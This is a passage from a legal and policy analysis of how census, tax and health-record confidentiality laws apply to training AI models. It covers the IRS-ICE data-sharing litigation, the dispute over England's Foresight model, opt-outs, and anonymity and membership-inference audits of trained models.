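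Denmark and the Netherlands also restrict statistical records to statistics and research, but they don't require the research to benefit the statistical office. The Statistics Netherlands Act of 2003 limits the office's data to statistical purposes but lets its director general give universities and similar bodies access to coded files for statistical or scientific research, with safeguards against identification. The research provision of Denmark's Data Protection Act has much the same effect. The Dutch contest to predict births could therefore go ahead as scientific research, whereas an American team would first have to explain how such predictions would improve the Census Bureau's data.

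### Whether training a model is a statistical purpose

Whether training counts as a statistical purpose under CIPSEA depends on what the model is for. Training appears to fit the definition because it estimates patterns across many people, and CIPSEA's list of statistical activities expressly includes the development of "models". But the list covers only models that support the description of the economy, society or the environment, and a developer can use the same training method to build models for very different uses.

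The agency might use a model to code occupations. People describe their jobs in their own words, such as "I do colour and cuts at a salon", and each answer needs a standard code before the agency can count hairdressers. The agency trains the model on answers that clerks have already coded, then uses it to code the rest. The model makes a decision about each person's record, but the codes are used only for statistics and have no effect on the person. The definition covers this method because it supports the description of groups. Its use is unlikely to be disputed if the agency trains, keeps and uses the model itself.

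The agency might also publish the weights so that firms can code their own personnel files. Training would still have had a statistical purpose, but publication must be judged separately, and section 9 forbids it if anyone could identify a respondent from the weights. Otherwise the weights are no more confidential than a published average, and people who download them have no duty to the agency, because CIPSEA's duties apply only to officers, employees and agents. The statutes have no intermediate category for weights that are safe to publish but unsuitable for some uses, such as screening job applicants. An agency that wanted to limit those uses would have to do so in a licence and enforce it.

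A model that scores individuals is the hardest case, and whether its use is statistical depends on whom it scores. If an agency trains a model on confidential survey answers and uses it to pick respondents for a benefits investigation, the use is plainly nonstatistical because it affects particular people who answered. If the agency applies the model to new claimants who never took the survey, CIPSEA's wording is less clear. Its phrase about rights and benefits protects a "respondent", which means someone who supplied information, was asked to supply it or is the subject of it. The new claimants may be none of these for that survey.

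There is still a good argument that the use is unlawful. Training is a use of the confidential answers, and an agency that trains a model to score claimants isn't trying to describe a group. The list of nonstatistical purposes is also open-ended. The Census Bureau tells researchers that they may not use data collected for statistics to make decisions about a specific individual or business, and it does not limit that rule to individuals in the data. On the other side, statisticians have long published regression coefficients from confidential surveys, and anyone can multiply those coefficients by a claimant's age and income to get a score. Nobody treats the original regression as unlawful because of that.

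The two situations seem to differ in the agency's intention at the time of training, which is hard to police. An agency could train a model to describe poverty, find that it predicts individual cases well and hand it to the benefits office a year later. Neither section 9 nor CIPSEA mentions trained weights, so it is unclear whether the second use still counts as a use of the survey answers. Congress could settle this by treating any model that an agency trains on confidential information as confidential too. That would protect respondents' trust but also stop the release of harmless models, including the occupation coder.

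Testing a model on survey records is easier to justify than training one because the result can be a statistic about a group, for example that an outside model estimated income correctly for 70 per cent of rural households. A researcher would still need to show that the work benefits the bureau, perhaps by testing whether the model could fill in missing answers.

### Audit selection as tax administration

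No general rule limits tax records to statistical use, so an IRS model that scores individuals can be lawful. Section 6103(h)(1) allows staff of the Treasury, the department that includes the IRS, to see returns when their duties in "tax administration" require it. The term includes assessment, collection, enforcement and the gathering of statistics. Choosing which returns to audit is part of enforcement, and building a model is a step towards that choice. The IRS has scored returns by formula for decades, using audits of randomly chosen returns to estimate which others are likely to understate the tax due.

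The IRS manual *Disclosure to certain Federal Officers and Employees for Tax Administration Purposes* (IRS, 2024) limits the permission to employees who need the information for a tax administration duty, so the agency's data scientists can't browse returns freely. Contractors don't count as Treasury employees and need a different exception. A benefits office that wanted to train its own fraud model on tax returns would also need its own exception, since having a similar purpose is not a ground for disclosure under section 6103.

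The manual also allows instructors to use real returns to teach human staff on rare occasions, provided they remove names, addresses and other identifying details. The redacted returns are still confidential, and instructors must collect the copies at the end of the class if the trainees don't keep them secure. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987) that removing identifying details does not take a document outside section 6103. If that reasoning applies to models, removing names from the training data would not be enough to take the weights outside section 6103, and the IRS would have to show that the weights themselves can't be connected with any taxpayer.

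The IRS has little reason to publish an audit model, because taxpayers who knew the formula could work around it. Section 6103 lets the IRS withhold its selection standards, and the data behind them, if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The secrecy that protects taxpayers' privacy also makes it harder for them to find out whether the model treats them fairly. Researchers who studied racial disparity in audits needed access to the underlying tax records.

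### The disclosures to immigration enforcement

In 2025 the IRS gave immigration officers tens of thousands of taxpayers' addresses, and the resulting lawsuits are a good test of how well section 6103 protects tax records. The government relied on section 6103(i)(2), an exception for enforcing criminal laws unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must give the taxpayer's name and address in a written request. The information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or proceeding, and they may use it only for that purpose.

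The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an information-sharing agreement in April 2025, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS matched most of the people it found by name and taxpayer number, without comparing addresses. The address field in ICE's request only had to contain five or nine digits, as a postcode would, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and government lawyers told a judge that a single ICE employee had received them.

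On 21 November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, blocked further sharing unless it strictly complied with the statute. On 5 February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts also barred ICE and its parent department from using the data they had already received. Six days later the IRS admitted that it had acted on some incomplete requests.

On 24 February a federal appeals court in Washington refused an injunction in a related case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, in which immigrant groups had challenged the agreement itself. Judge Harry Edwards found that the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses without a court order, as Bloomberg Government reported in *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). The court also rejected the argument that Congress never meant the exception to allow mass disclosure of addresses, finding no such limit in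 the text.

Two days later Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as Hussein (2026) reported in *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times.'* That is the number of people the IRS had matched by taxpayer number. The agency had estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 cases, or under 2,400 people, involved a potentially incomplete or insufficient address. Her figure is higher because she counted every case in which nobody had checked the address. Her reading follows the statute more closely, since the IRS must have a valid request before it discloses anything. But she made the finding in a preliminary order while the case was on appeal, so it isn't a final judgment.

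The appeals court upheld her block on 8 September 2026. It held that the matching procedure probably violated the statute because it didn't require ICE to supply an address and didn't limit the information to officials working on the case. Raymond quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The ruling is consistent with the February decision because the earlier panel considered the agreement as written, while this one considered what the IRS actually did. Judge Patricia Millett joined both decisions.

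After the Medicaid disclosures, the health department could publish a new policy with better reasons and get part of what it wanted. Under the strict tax statute, the IRS can't make up for a missing address by giving better reasons. The statute's exception also doesn't allow model training, because each request must concern a named taxpayer and recipients may use the information only for that person's case.

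However, under the February ruling, scale alone does not bar disclosure. If ICE supplied a proper address and a responsible official for each of a million people, the IRS could probably answer every request. The addresses had also left the IRS before any court acted, and the appeals judges described such disclosures as "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). The Massachusetts order forbids ICE from relying on the information, which would arguably cover a model trained on it, but enforcing the order against such a model would require someone to know that it existed.

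The government has appealed against that order too. At a hearing on 7 October 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Title 13 has no exception for criminal investigations comparable to the one in tax law, so census answers are safer than tax returns under current law. Congress can change that, as it did during the Second World War, when it suspended census confidentiality. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington.

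## Consent, opt-outs and the dispute over England's Foresight model

Census and tax secrecy laws protect everyone in the files equally, whereas the rules for English health records rely on consent, opt-outs and approval by independent bodies. All three became contentious after researchers trained an AI model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people in England.

### Consent, opt-out and independent approval

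Consent is permission that a person gives in advance, knowing how her record will be used. If she doesn't answer, researchers may not use it. Consent protects her control over her information, and it works best for a narrow purpose. A patient who agrees to an asthma study has not agreed to a model that predicts every disease. Asking 57 million people would also be slow, and many would never reply.

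An opt-out lets researchers use a person's record unless that person objects. It protects only people who know about the use and object, and only if the organisation applies their objection.

Approval by an independent body means a committee outside the project decides whether the purpose is acceptable and the data are necessary. It protects patients who know nothing about the project, and it can hold an organisation to what it promised when it collected the data. But a committee can't know what each patient wants, and some patients will object to projects it approves.

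England has two opt-outs. A type 1 opt-out, which patients register with their general practitioner (GP), stops their GP record from leaving the practice for anything except their own care. The national data opt-out, which began in 2018, covers the use of confidential information from across the health service for research or planning. It has wide exceptions. For example, the health service did not apply it to pandemic work and does not apply it to data it regards as anonymised.

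### How Foresight works

*Foresight* (2022) describes the first version of the model. Software converted the diagnoses, drugs and procedures in doctors' notes into codes, and the model was trained to forecast the codes that came next. According to Ellershaw (2025), a set of slides about the later national model also titled *Foresight*, the first version was trained on data from hospital patients, 1.5 million of them at King's College Hospital in London.

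The national model uses records that are already coded. Like life2vec, it treats a life as a sequence of events, but it is trained only to predict the next event, as a chatbot is trained to predict the next word. It has 243 million weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 codes. The team trained it from scratch in four days on eight Nvidia chips.

To estimate a patient's risk, the model generates many possible continuations of the patient's history. If 3 out of 100 continuations contain a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 3 per cent. The same model can therefore estimate the risk of any event in its vocabulary, including diseases that nobody selected in advance as prediction targets.

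The records run from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 51 million people and 13 billion events. The difference probably comes from different versions of the dataset.

The team planned to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. It would compare them with those of a logistic regression, a much simpler method that would use a patient's codes but not their order. It also planned to score the predictions separately by age, sex and ethnicity.

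### The COVID-19 data and the umbrella project

In 2020 the health service began collecting, for COVID-19 purposes only, the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not registered a type 1 opt-out. The restriction was part of the agreement with GPs, because each practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records.

Researchers could access these data through a consortium that studied COVID-19 and heart disease, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The centre is part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health records. Baroness Merron, a health minister, confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025) that NHS England had one data sharing agreement with the whole consortium. More than 100 projects ran under this agreement without going through NHS England's own independent review, according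 to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) by medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records.

NHS England normally sends applications to its Advisory Group for Data, which includes independent members. If an application involves GP data, a second group also reviews it, with members from the British Medical Association (BMA), which is the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Projects under the umbrella went instead to the consortium's own Approvals and Oversight Board, which included members of the public in its reviews and took about a month on average to decide.

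Foresight took this shorter route. HDR UK's *Foresight*, the project's entry in a public register of data uses, gives a start date of 3 December 2023 and a latest approval date of 22 December, and its field for other approval committees is blank. The blank field proves little by itself, but medConfidential also searched the published minutes of NHS England's advisory groups and found no discussion of the project.

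The register entry describes Foresight as a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic" that could help with future pandemics. It also describes one model "for all diseases in all individuals" and suggests using it for screening and simulated clinical trials. Whether the project kept to its permitted purpose depends largely on which description one takes as the real one.

### The announcement, the objection and the pause

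The universities announced the model on 7 May 2025 in NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, saying that Foresight could predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses, and so help the health service prevent illness. King's College London stressed that the model and the data would stay under the health service's control.

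The doctors' organisations said they had not known about Foresight. On 29 May their joint IT committee emailed NHS England, asking it to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and to stop processing the data in the meantime. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, and Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, was concerned that the data had been used beyond its scope. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

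In June, according to medConfidential's reading of the Advisory Group for Data's minutes, NHS England ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects, and the advisory group then did not support most of the projects that the consortium's board had approved but that had not yet begun. This is good evidence that the board had applied a looser standard than NHS England's, but it doesn't settle the case of Foresight, which the group never assessed.

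In July medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO, arguing that NHS England had promised independent review and a public register of data uses, but that Foresight had bypassed the review and was not on the register. It also argued that permission granted for pandemic work in 2020 could not cover a general-purpose model begun in 2023, and that HDR UK had taken decisions that legally belonged to NHS England.

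### The 2026 preprint and the state of the case

In August 2026 the researchers posted a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E. It contains no test results, for reasons quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. Before the pause, the researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full training set, and had calculated performance scores inside the secure data environment. They had not yet asked NHS England to check those scores for release, and after the pause they could no longer access them. As a result, nobody outside the environment has seen whether Foresight beats the simple regression.

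medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the researchers must now produce checked results, admit that the 2025 press release had no basis, or admit that they took results out unchecked. There is another possibility. Most of the announcement was about what the model could do one day, and researchers can state hopes without any scores. The criticism fits NHS England's case study better, since it says that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare.

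The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through the complainant. The ICO's disclosure log (2025) shows that in September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. According to medConfidential, the regulator decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, and that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but it accepted NHS England's view that this was COVID-19 research. medConfidential says the investigation report seems not to be public. Without it, outsiders cannot check how the regulator judged the project's purpose.

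The project remains paused, and medConfidential says that HDR UK has not submitted it to the Advisory Group for Data. In 2026 a government direction allowed the pandemic GP data to be reused for other purposes, so a new application for Foresight could rest on a wider permission than the one available in 2023. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, warns of a further proposed change that would move control of patient records from GPs to politicians.

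### The case for the researchers and the case for the critics

The researchers' best argument is that national data includes people whom smaller datasets miss. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 15 of the earlier model's 1.5 million patients, but in about 570 people across England. A model can learn little from 15 histories. In pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*, the lead researcher said that a model must encounter all kinds of patients in training if it is to benefit them all, and that research often leaves out minorities and people with rare diseases. According to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, the health service's population is larger and more ethnically diverse than those of other countries with similarly detailed records.

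They can also say that they kept the data safe. Only approved researchers worked with the records, and the model never left the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computers, could see neither the records nor the model. If the concern is that a stranger might read someone's medical history, no one has shown that Foresight caused this.

However, covering everyone does not guarantee a fair model. Checking performance by ethnicity requires good ethnicity records, which the health service has long lacked. NHS England built a better ethnicity dataset during the pandemic, but medConfidential points out that the preprint does not list it as a source. The dataset is also missing from HDR UK's register entry. The team may have found another way to improve the records, but the claim about minorities depends on test scores that nobody has published.

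The critics' best argument is about trust, and it holds even if no data leak and the model works. The health service collected the GP data in an emergency, for a stated purpose. If it can stretch that purpose afterwards, patients and doctors have no reason to believe it in the next emergency. Ellershaw's slides give this argument some support, because only the second of the three aims they list is about COVID-19. The first is to show that the health service can train AI on national data, and the third is to stimulate debate about using its data for all patient care. But the slides also state repeatedly that the data were available for COVID-19 research only, and NHS England's case study describes work beyond COVID-19 as a later step. The planned tests were also about the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic.

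Testing Foresight on a narrow set of questions doesn't limit what it can predict. If Foresight was COVID-19 research, then a model able to predict any coded disease counts as pandemic research whenever its builders test it on pandemic questions. The strongest reason to think the missing review mattered is that independent reviewers could have asked whether a smaller model would have answered those questions.

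The critics' complaint about opt-outs needs some qualification. ZME Science reports that the project left out the records of people who had refused to share their GP data, but that this refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations and national registries. The type 1 opt-out therefore worked as designed. The national opt-out was not applied because of the pandemic exception, which medConfidential accepts as legitimate for genuine pandemic work. If Foresight was not pandemic work, the exception does not justify setting the opt-out aside. NHS England could still argue that the opt-out does not cover data without names and numbers. medConfidential responds that such data are still personal, which is also the ICO's position on pseudonymised data.

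If a patient objects now, removing her record from the dataset does not remove its influence from the trained model. The team could delete the weights and train again without her record. Training took four days the first time, so ZME Science's claim that removal is impossible is too strong for a model of this size. An operator could retrain every year and leave out everyone who had objected since the last run. The published plans for Foresight do not include this, and it would be far more expensive for a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

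### care.data, the 2021 plan and trust

Two attempts to collect GP records nationally had already failed in England. Under care.data, announced in 2013, the health service planned to copy GP records into a central database and link them with hospital records. It sent a leaflet to households in January 2014, but many people did not remember receiving one. The health service paused the scheme within weeks and abandoned it in 2016. By then more than a million people had objected to their records being shared.

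In May 2021 the health service announced a similar collection, GP Data for Planning and Research, with only a few weeks for patients to object. The government postponed it twice that summer and did not set a new date. In an August 2026 letter to Parliament's health committee, James Frith, the health innovation minister, said the plan had pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1 per cent of the population to above 5 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). The starting figure looks too low, because about a million objections from the care.data period passed into the national opt-out in 2018, and a million people is close to 2 per cent of England's population. Even so, at least a million more people seem to have opted out in 2021.

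Frith's letter was mainly about Palantir, the American company that supplies the health service's Federated Data Platform, a system for joining up hospital data. About 20,000 people opted out when the health service announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more, only about 0.1 per cent of the population, did so in the four months before the letter. Frith attributed the recent rise to media interest, but also warned that mistrust of Palantir could stop patients from sharing data.

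These numbers support the critics' warning that a badly handled project can cause later projects to lose data. They don't show that Foresight had this effect, since Frith connected the recent rise with Palantir. Opt-out rates are also a poor measure of public approval. The big rise came after a widely publicised plan, so a low rate may mean only that few people have heard what is happening. An organisation can keep opt-outs low by not publicising its plans, and independent review is the safeguard that still works when it does so.

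### The opt-out in the European Health Data Space

Article 71 of the European Health Data Space Regulation gives everyone in the EU a right to opt out of the secondary use of their health data under that law. They do not have to give a reason and can change their minds at any time. Each country must provide a simple way to opt out.

Suppose that Maja, the Danish hairdresser, opts out in 2030. Health data access bodies can then no longer include her identifiable records in new permits, even permits for pseudonymised data. They must also exclude her records when an applicant asks only for anonymous statistics, because calculating the statistics would mean processing her records. In England, by contrast, the health service can set the national opt-out aside if it regards the data as anonymised.

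Permits issued before a patient opts out stay valid, so a company that already holds one may keep using her record until the permit expires. Article 71 also does not require anyone to retrain a model. Hospitals whose data no longer identifies her do not have to re-identify her just to apply her opt-out.

Countries may also pass laws that override opt-outs, but only if several conditions hold together:

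- The applicant is a public body with a public health mandate, or an organisation that carries out public health tasks or works on a public authority's behalf.
- The purpose is public health protection, policymaking, official statistics or scientific research for important reasons of public interest.
- The applicant cannot get the data by other means in time and under equivalent conditions.
- The applicant explains why the exception is necessary.

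The national law must also protect people's fundamental rights. A company training a triage model for itself could not use this exception. A university building something like Foresight could use it only if a public authority had commissioned the work or given it public health tasks, and if a dataset without the objectors would be inadequate. Under the last condition, a government that wants to override opt-outs has to explain what the missing records would have added, which makes the supposed harm from opt-outs a legal question.

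### Whether opt-outs make the data unrepresentative

The usual argument against opt-outs is that they leave researchers with unrepresentative data, meaning data that do not match the population in the features that matter to the question. It rests on these premises:

1. Enough people opt out to affect the result.
2. The people who opt out differ from those who stay in ways that matter to the model.
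3. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for the difference.

When people opt out, the error in an average calculated from the remaining records is the share who opt out multiplied by the difference between the averages for those who leave and those who stay. If 5 per cent of people opt out, and 10 per cent of those who stay and 15 per cent of those who leave have depression, the records show a rate of 10 per cent, while the true rate is 10.25 per cent. That error of 0.25 percentage points is small for most purposes.

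At England's current rate, opt-outs probably do little damage to the accuracy of national averages, but they can do more in small groups. If 30 per cent of a minority opted out, and the difference in depression between people who opt out and people who don't were the same as before, the true rate in that group would be 11.5 per cent, against a recorded 10. The errors would therefore be largest in the groups researchers say they care about most. Opt-outs also leave fewer patients with rare diseases in the data. A 5 per cent opt-out would reduce the 570 people with the disease described earlier to about 540, and to fewer still if people with unusual histories are more worried about being recognised.

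The evidence on who opts out is thin. The health service publishes counts of national opt-outs by age, sex and area, but these don't show whether people with a particular diagnosis or ethnic background opt out more often. A 2009 review by Kho and colleagues in the *British Medical Journal* covered 17 studies in which researchers asked patients for permission to use their records. Patients who agreed often differed from those who didn't, but the differences had no consistent direction or size, so it would be a mistake to assume that objectors are always sicker, richer or more educated.

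Data from volunteers can be much less representative of the population than data collected under an opt-out. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about 9 million people and recruited about 500,000, or roughly 5 per cent. Its participants smoked less than the general population, and those aged 70 to 74 died at roughly half the national rate. An opt-out that 5 per cent of people use, by contrast, keeps most of the population in the data.

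Post-stratification can correct part of the bias that opt-outs introduce. It reweights the records so that each group has the same share as in the population. If too few young women remain in the data, each one counts for slightly more. This works when people who opt out resemble those of the same age, sex and area who stay, so it fails when the reason for opting out is medical, for example if people with HIV or a history of psychiatric care are more likely to object. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing records that are unlike any left in the data.

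Even if all three premises were true, the case for abolishing opt-outs would also depend on people continuing to tell their doctors the truth after losing the right to object. If some stopped, the records would become less accurate for every use, including treatment. Frith's warning about patients who stop sharing data raises a similar worry, but Frith's figures count opt-outs and do not measure what patients withhold from their doctors.

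There is a limit to how much uncertainty opt-outs can add to a model's test results. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly for 80 per cent of the patients in the data, and 5 per cent of the population has opted out. Its true accuracy would be 76 per cent if it were wrong about every missing person and 81 per cent if it were right about all of them. An evaluator can publish that range without knowing anything about the people who opted out. For a group with the same measured accuracy but a 30 per cent opt-out rate, the range is 56 to 86 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

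## Whether a trained model still holds personal data, and how disclosure is limited

Purpose limits, opt-outs and health data permits protect personal data, but under the GDPR and its British version those protections end when the data become anonymous. If a trained model is also anonymous, its owner can sell it to anyone, and the people whose records shaped it have no say. The definition of anonymity therefore matters for both the records and the model's weights.

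### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose Maja, the Danish hairdresser, has had three children. Her hospital records list three deliveries under the code 48213, each with a date. Over 20 years a birth can fall on any of 7,305 days, which allows about 65 billion sets of three dates (7,305 × 7,305 × 7,305, divided by 6 because the order doesn't matter). If a million other women in a file had also given birth three times in those years, the chance that any of them shared Maja's dates would be about 1 in 65,000. Siblings usually arrive a few years apart, so some sets are likelier than others, but the number of realistic sets would have to be thousands of times smaller before matches became common.

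medConfidential (2015) estimated that two children's dates of birth are unique to one family about 90 per cent of the time, even though there are only about 27 million possible pairs of dates.

Maja's colleagues and her children's school know these birthdays, so any of them who could search the file would find her row and everything linked to it. A statistician could keep only the year of each date, but that would remove much of the information used by a model that learns from the timing of events.

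Researchers who use UK Biobank, the large volunteer study, have repeatedly uploaded its data to the code-sharing site GitHub by accident, and Biobank has issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, describe one file with hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. Biobank replied that the data were "de-identified" and that nobody had identified a participant against their will. The *Guardian* then correctly identified one participant from two easily known facts.

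### The legal tests for anonymity

Under the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if someone could single her out by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology available. Data can therefore count as anonymous even if some chance of identification remains. Deciding whose means count is difficult, because the hospital that replaced Maja's number with a code can reverse that step, while a university that receives the coded file cannot.

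In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that whether coded data are personal can depend on who holds them and which legal duty is at issue. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the writers. The board still had to tell the writers that it would pass on their comments, because that duty arose when it collected them and knew who the writers were.

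The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this ruling to hospitals in a draft that it published for consultation in July 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), if a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, regulators judge anonymity from the institute's position. If a contractor analyses the records on the hospital's behalf, they judge it from the hospital's position, so the data stay personal. The draft adds several limits:

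- If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the records to somebody who could identify the patients, the records are personal for the institute too.
- A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical safeguards.
- Holders should not rely on the argument that nobody has a motive to identify anyone.
- Anonymous data become personal again if better techniques make identification a realistic prospect.

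The draft also gives holders three checks, which test whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to another source, or infer something about that person. Data are anonymous if they pass all three and need further analysis otherwise. Maja's row fails the first two. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and the Digital Omnibus talks have also touched on the definition of personal data, so the European position could still change.

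British guidance is similar. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which the regulator is now reviewing, the same information can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. The ICO recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person who uses public sources and ordinary investigative methods, would succeed in identifying people.

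A British case limits how much a data holder can gain from this approach. In 2017 and 2018 hackers attacked the retailer DSG, affecting at least 14 million people according to the ICO (2026). For most of the payment cards, they got only the number and expiry date, without the cardholder's name. DSG argued that it had no duty to protect those details from the hackers, since they couldn't tell whose they were. In *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument, holding that a company that can identify its customers must protect their data against everyone, including hackers who can't identify them. Otherwise, the judges noted, a company would have no duty to guard against ransomware, which harms people whether or not the attacker knows their names. The case arose under the 1998 Data Protection Act, but the law firm HSF Kramer, in *DSG v ICO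 cyber security obligations under UK data protection law*, expects the same reasoning to apply under current law.

A recipient may be able to treat a coded file as anonymous while the hospital that sent it must still inform patients and protect the data. The same reasoning would apply to a model. An agency that holds both the weights and the training records can compare them, so the weights are more likely to be personal data for the agency than for a foreign clinic that receives only the weights. If the agency publishes the weights online, the means that anyone who might download them could use to identify people also become relevant.

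### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a record if it holds information about one person that could not be inferred from general patterns. Suppose researchers give a model Maja's history up to the day before her injury, and it assigns a 30 per cent probability to a torn calf muscle the next day. Very few 26-year-old hairdressers tear a calf muscle on any given day, so a model that had learned only general patterns would assign a tiny fraction of 1 per cent, and the extra probability must come from her own record.

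Most tests for memorisation use membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in its training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard attack, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker trains several imitation models, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls, and so knows which records each one used. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker trains a classifier to recognise that difference in the shadow models, then applies it to the real model's answers about the person's record. A later version, the likelihood-ratio attack, examines one record at a time and compares how confident models are about it when they were trained on it and when they weren't.

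Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, requires the attacker to already have Maja's record or a good part of it. Learning that her record was used reveals a diagnosis if the data came only from an HIV clinic, but almost nothing if the data came from every resident of Denmark. In the second case, the greater danger is that someone who knows a few facts about Maja could prompt the model to supply the others. Membership inference is still a useful test for national models, because an attacker who can't tell whether her record was used will probably not be able to extract what it contained.

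Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect attack gives 100.

### Experiments on health and tabular records

Models trained on patients' histories have leaked little in published tests. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such test on a model of electronic health records. The researchers entered part of each patient's history and compared the probabilities the model gave for patients inside and outside its training data. The probabilities were slightly higher for patients in the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

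*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) audits a similar model at three stages of training. The researchers gave the model the first events in patients' histories and asked it to reconstruct the rest. It did better when they supplied more events, but it did almost as well for patients who weren't in its training data, so the improvement came mostly from general medical patterns. They also tested whether prompts that fitted only one patient's history would lead the model to disclose depression, and found no excess disclosure.

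One test in the audit did detect that the model had memorized data. The researchers gave patients random labels and trained the model on them. A random label has no connection with a patient's age or illness, so a model can beat chance only by remembering it. The model beat chance slightly, and the effect was visible across the whole group of patients. This shows that a model of this kind can retain facts about individuals, which the other tests could not distinguish from good medical prediction. The researchers caution that it doesn't prove that the original model, which was not trained on such labels, leaks clinical information.

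Language models fine-tuned on tables are much more exposed. *Tab-MIA* (2025) tested four open language models fine-tuned on tables in six text formats. Some attacks reached an AUC above 95 per cent after very little fine-tuning. Attacks were less successful on wordier formats such as HTML and JSON. These results matter for the plan to turn register entries into biographies and fine-tune a chatbot's underlying model on them, but they may not transfer, because the three-page Dutch biographies are much longer than a table row.

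Tabular foundation models, which predict a missing column in a user's table without further training, carry a similar risk. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports a likelihood-ratio attack on two of them, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using a public table of maternal health records. It gives a separate AUC for each patient instead of a single average, which could have hidden that the worst-affected patients were highly vulnerable.

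The size of the training set probably explains much of the gap between these results. Each patient in a small hospital table has a lot of influence, and repeated training on it encourages a model to memorise. Yeom and colleagues proved in 2018 that an attacker's advantage is limited by how much better a model performs on its training data than on new data, and that difference tends to be largest with few patients. A model trained on millions of residents should therefore leak less about a typical person, but a resident with a unique history may still be as exposed as the worst-placed rows. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* warns that the standard shadow-model attack can substantially underestimate leakage, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

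### When a model counts as anonymous in EU law

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is ever personal data itself. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects some developers' view that weights are only numbers and therefore always anonymous. Information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in a mathematical form, and someone may be able to recover it. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Regulators have to judge all other models case by case.

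For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means that its developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

1. that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
2. that somebody obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

The EDPB requires the likelihoods to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so an average attack score is not enough. The row-by-row method in the maternal health experiment is closer to what is required.

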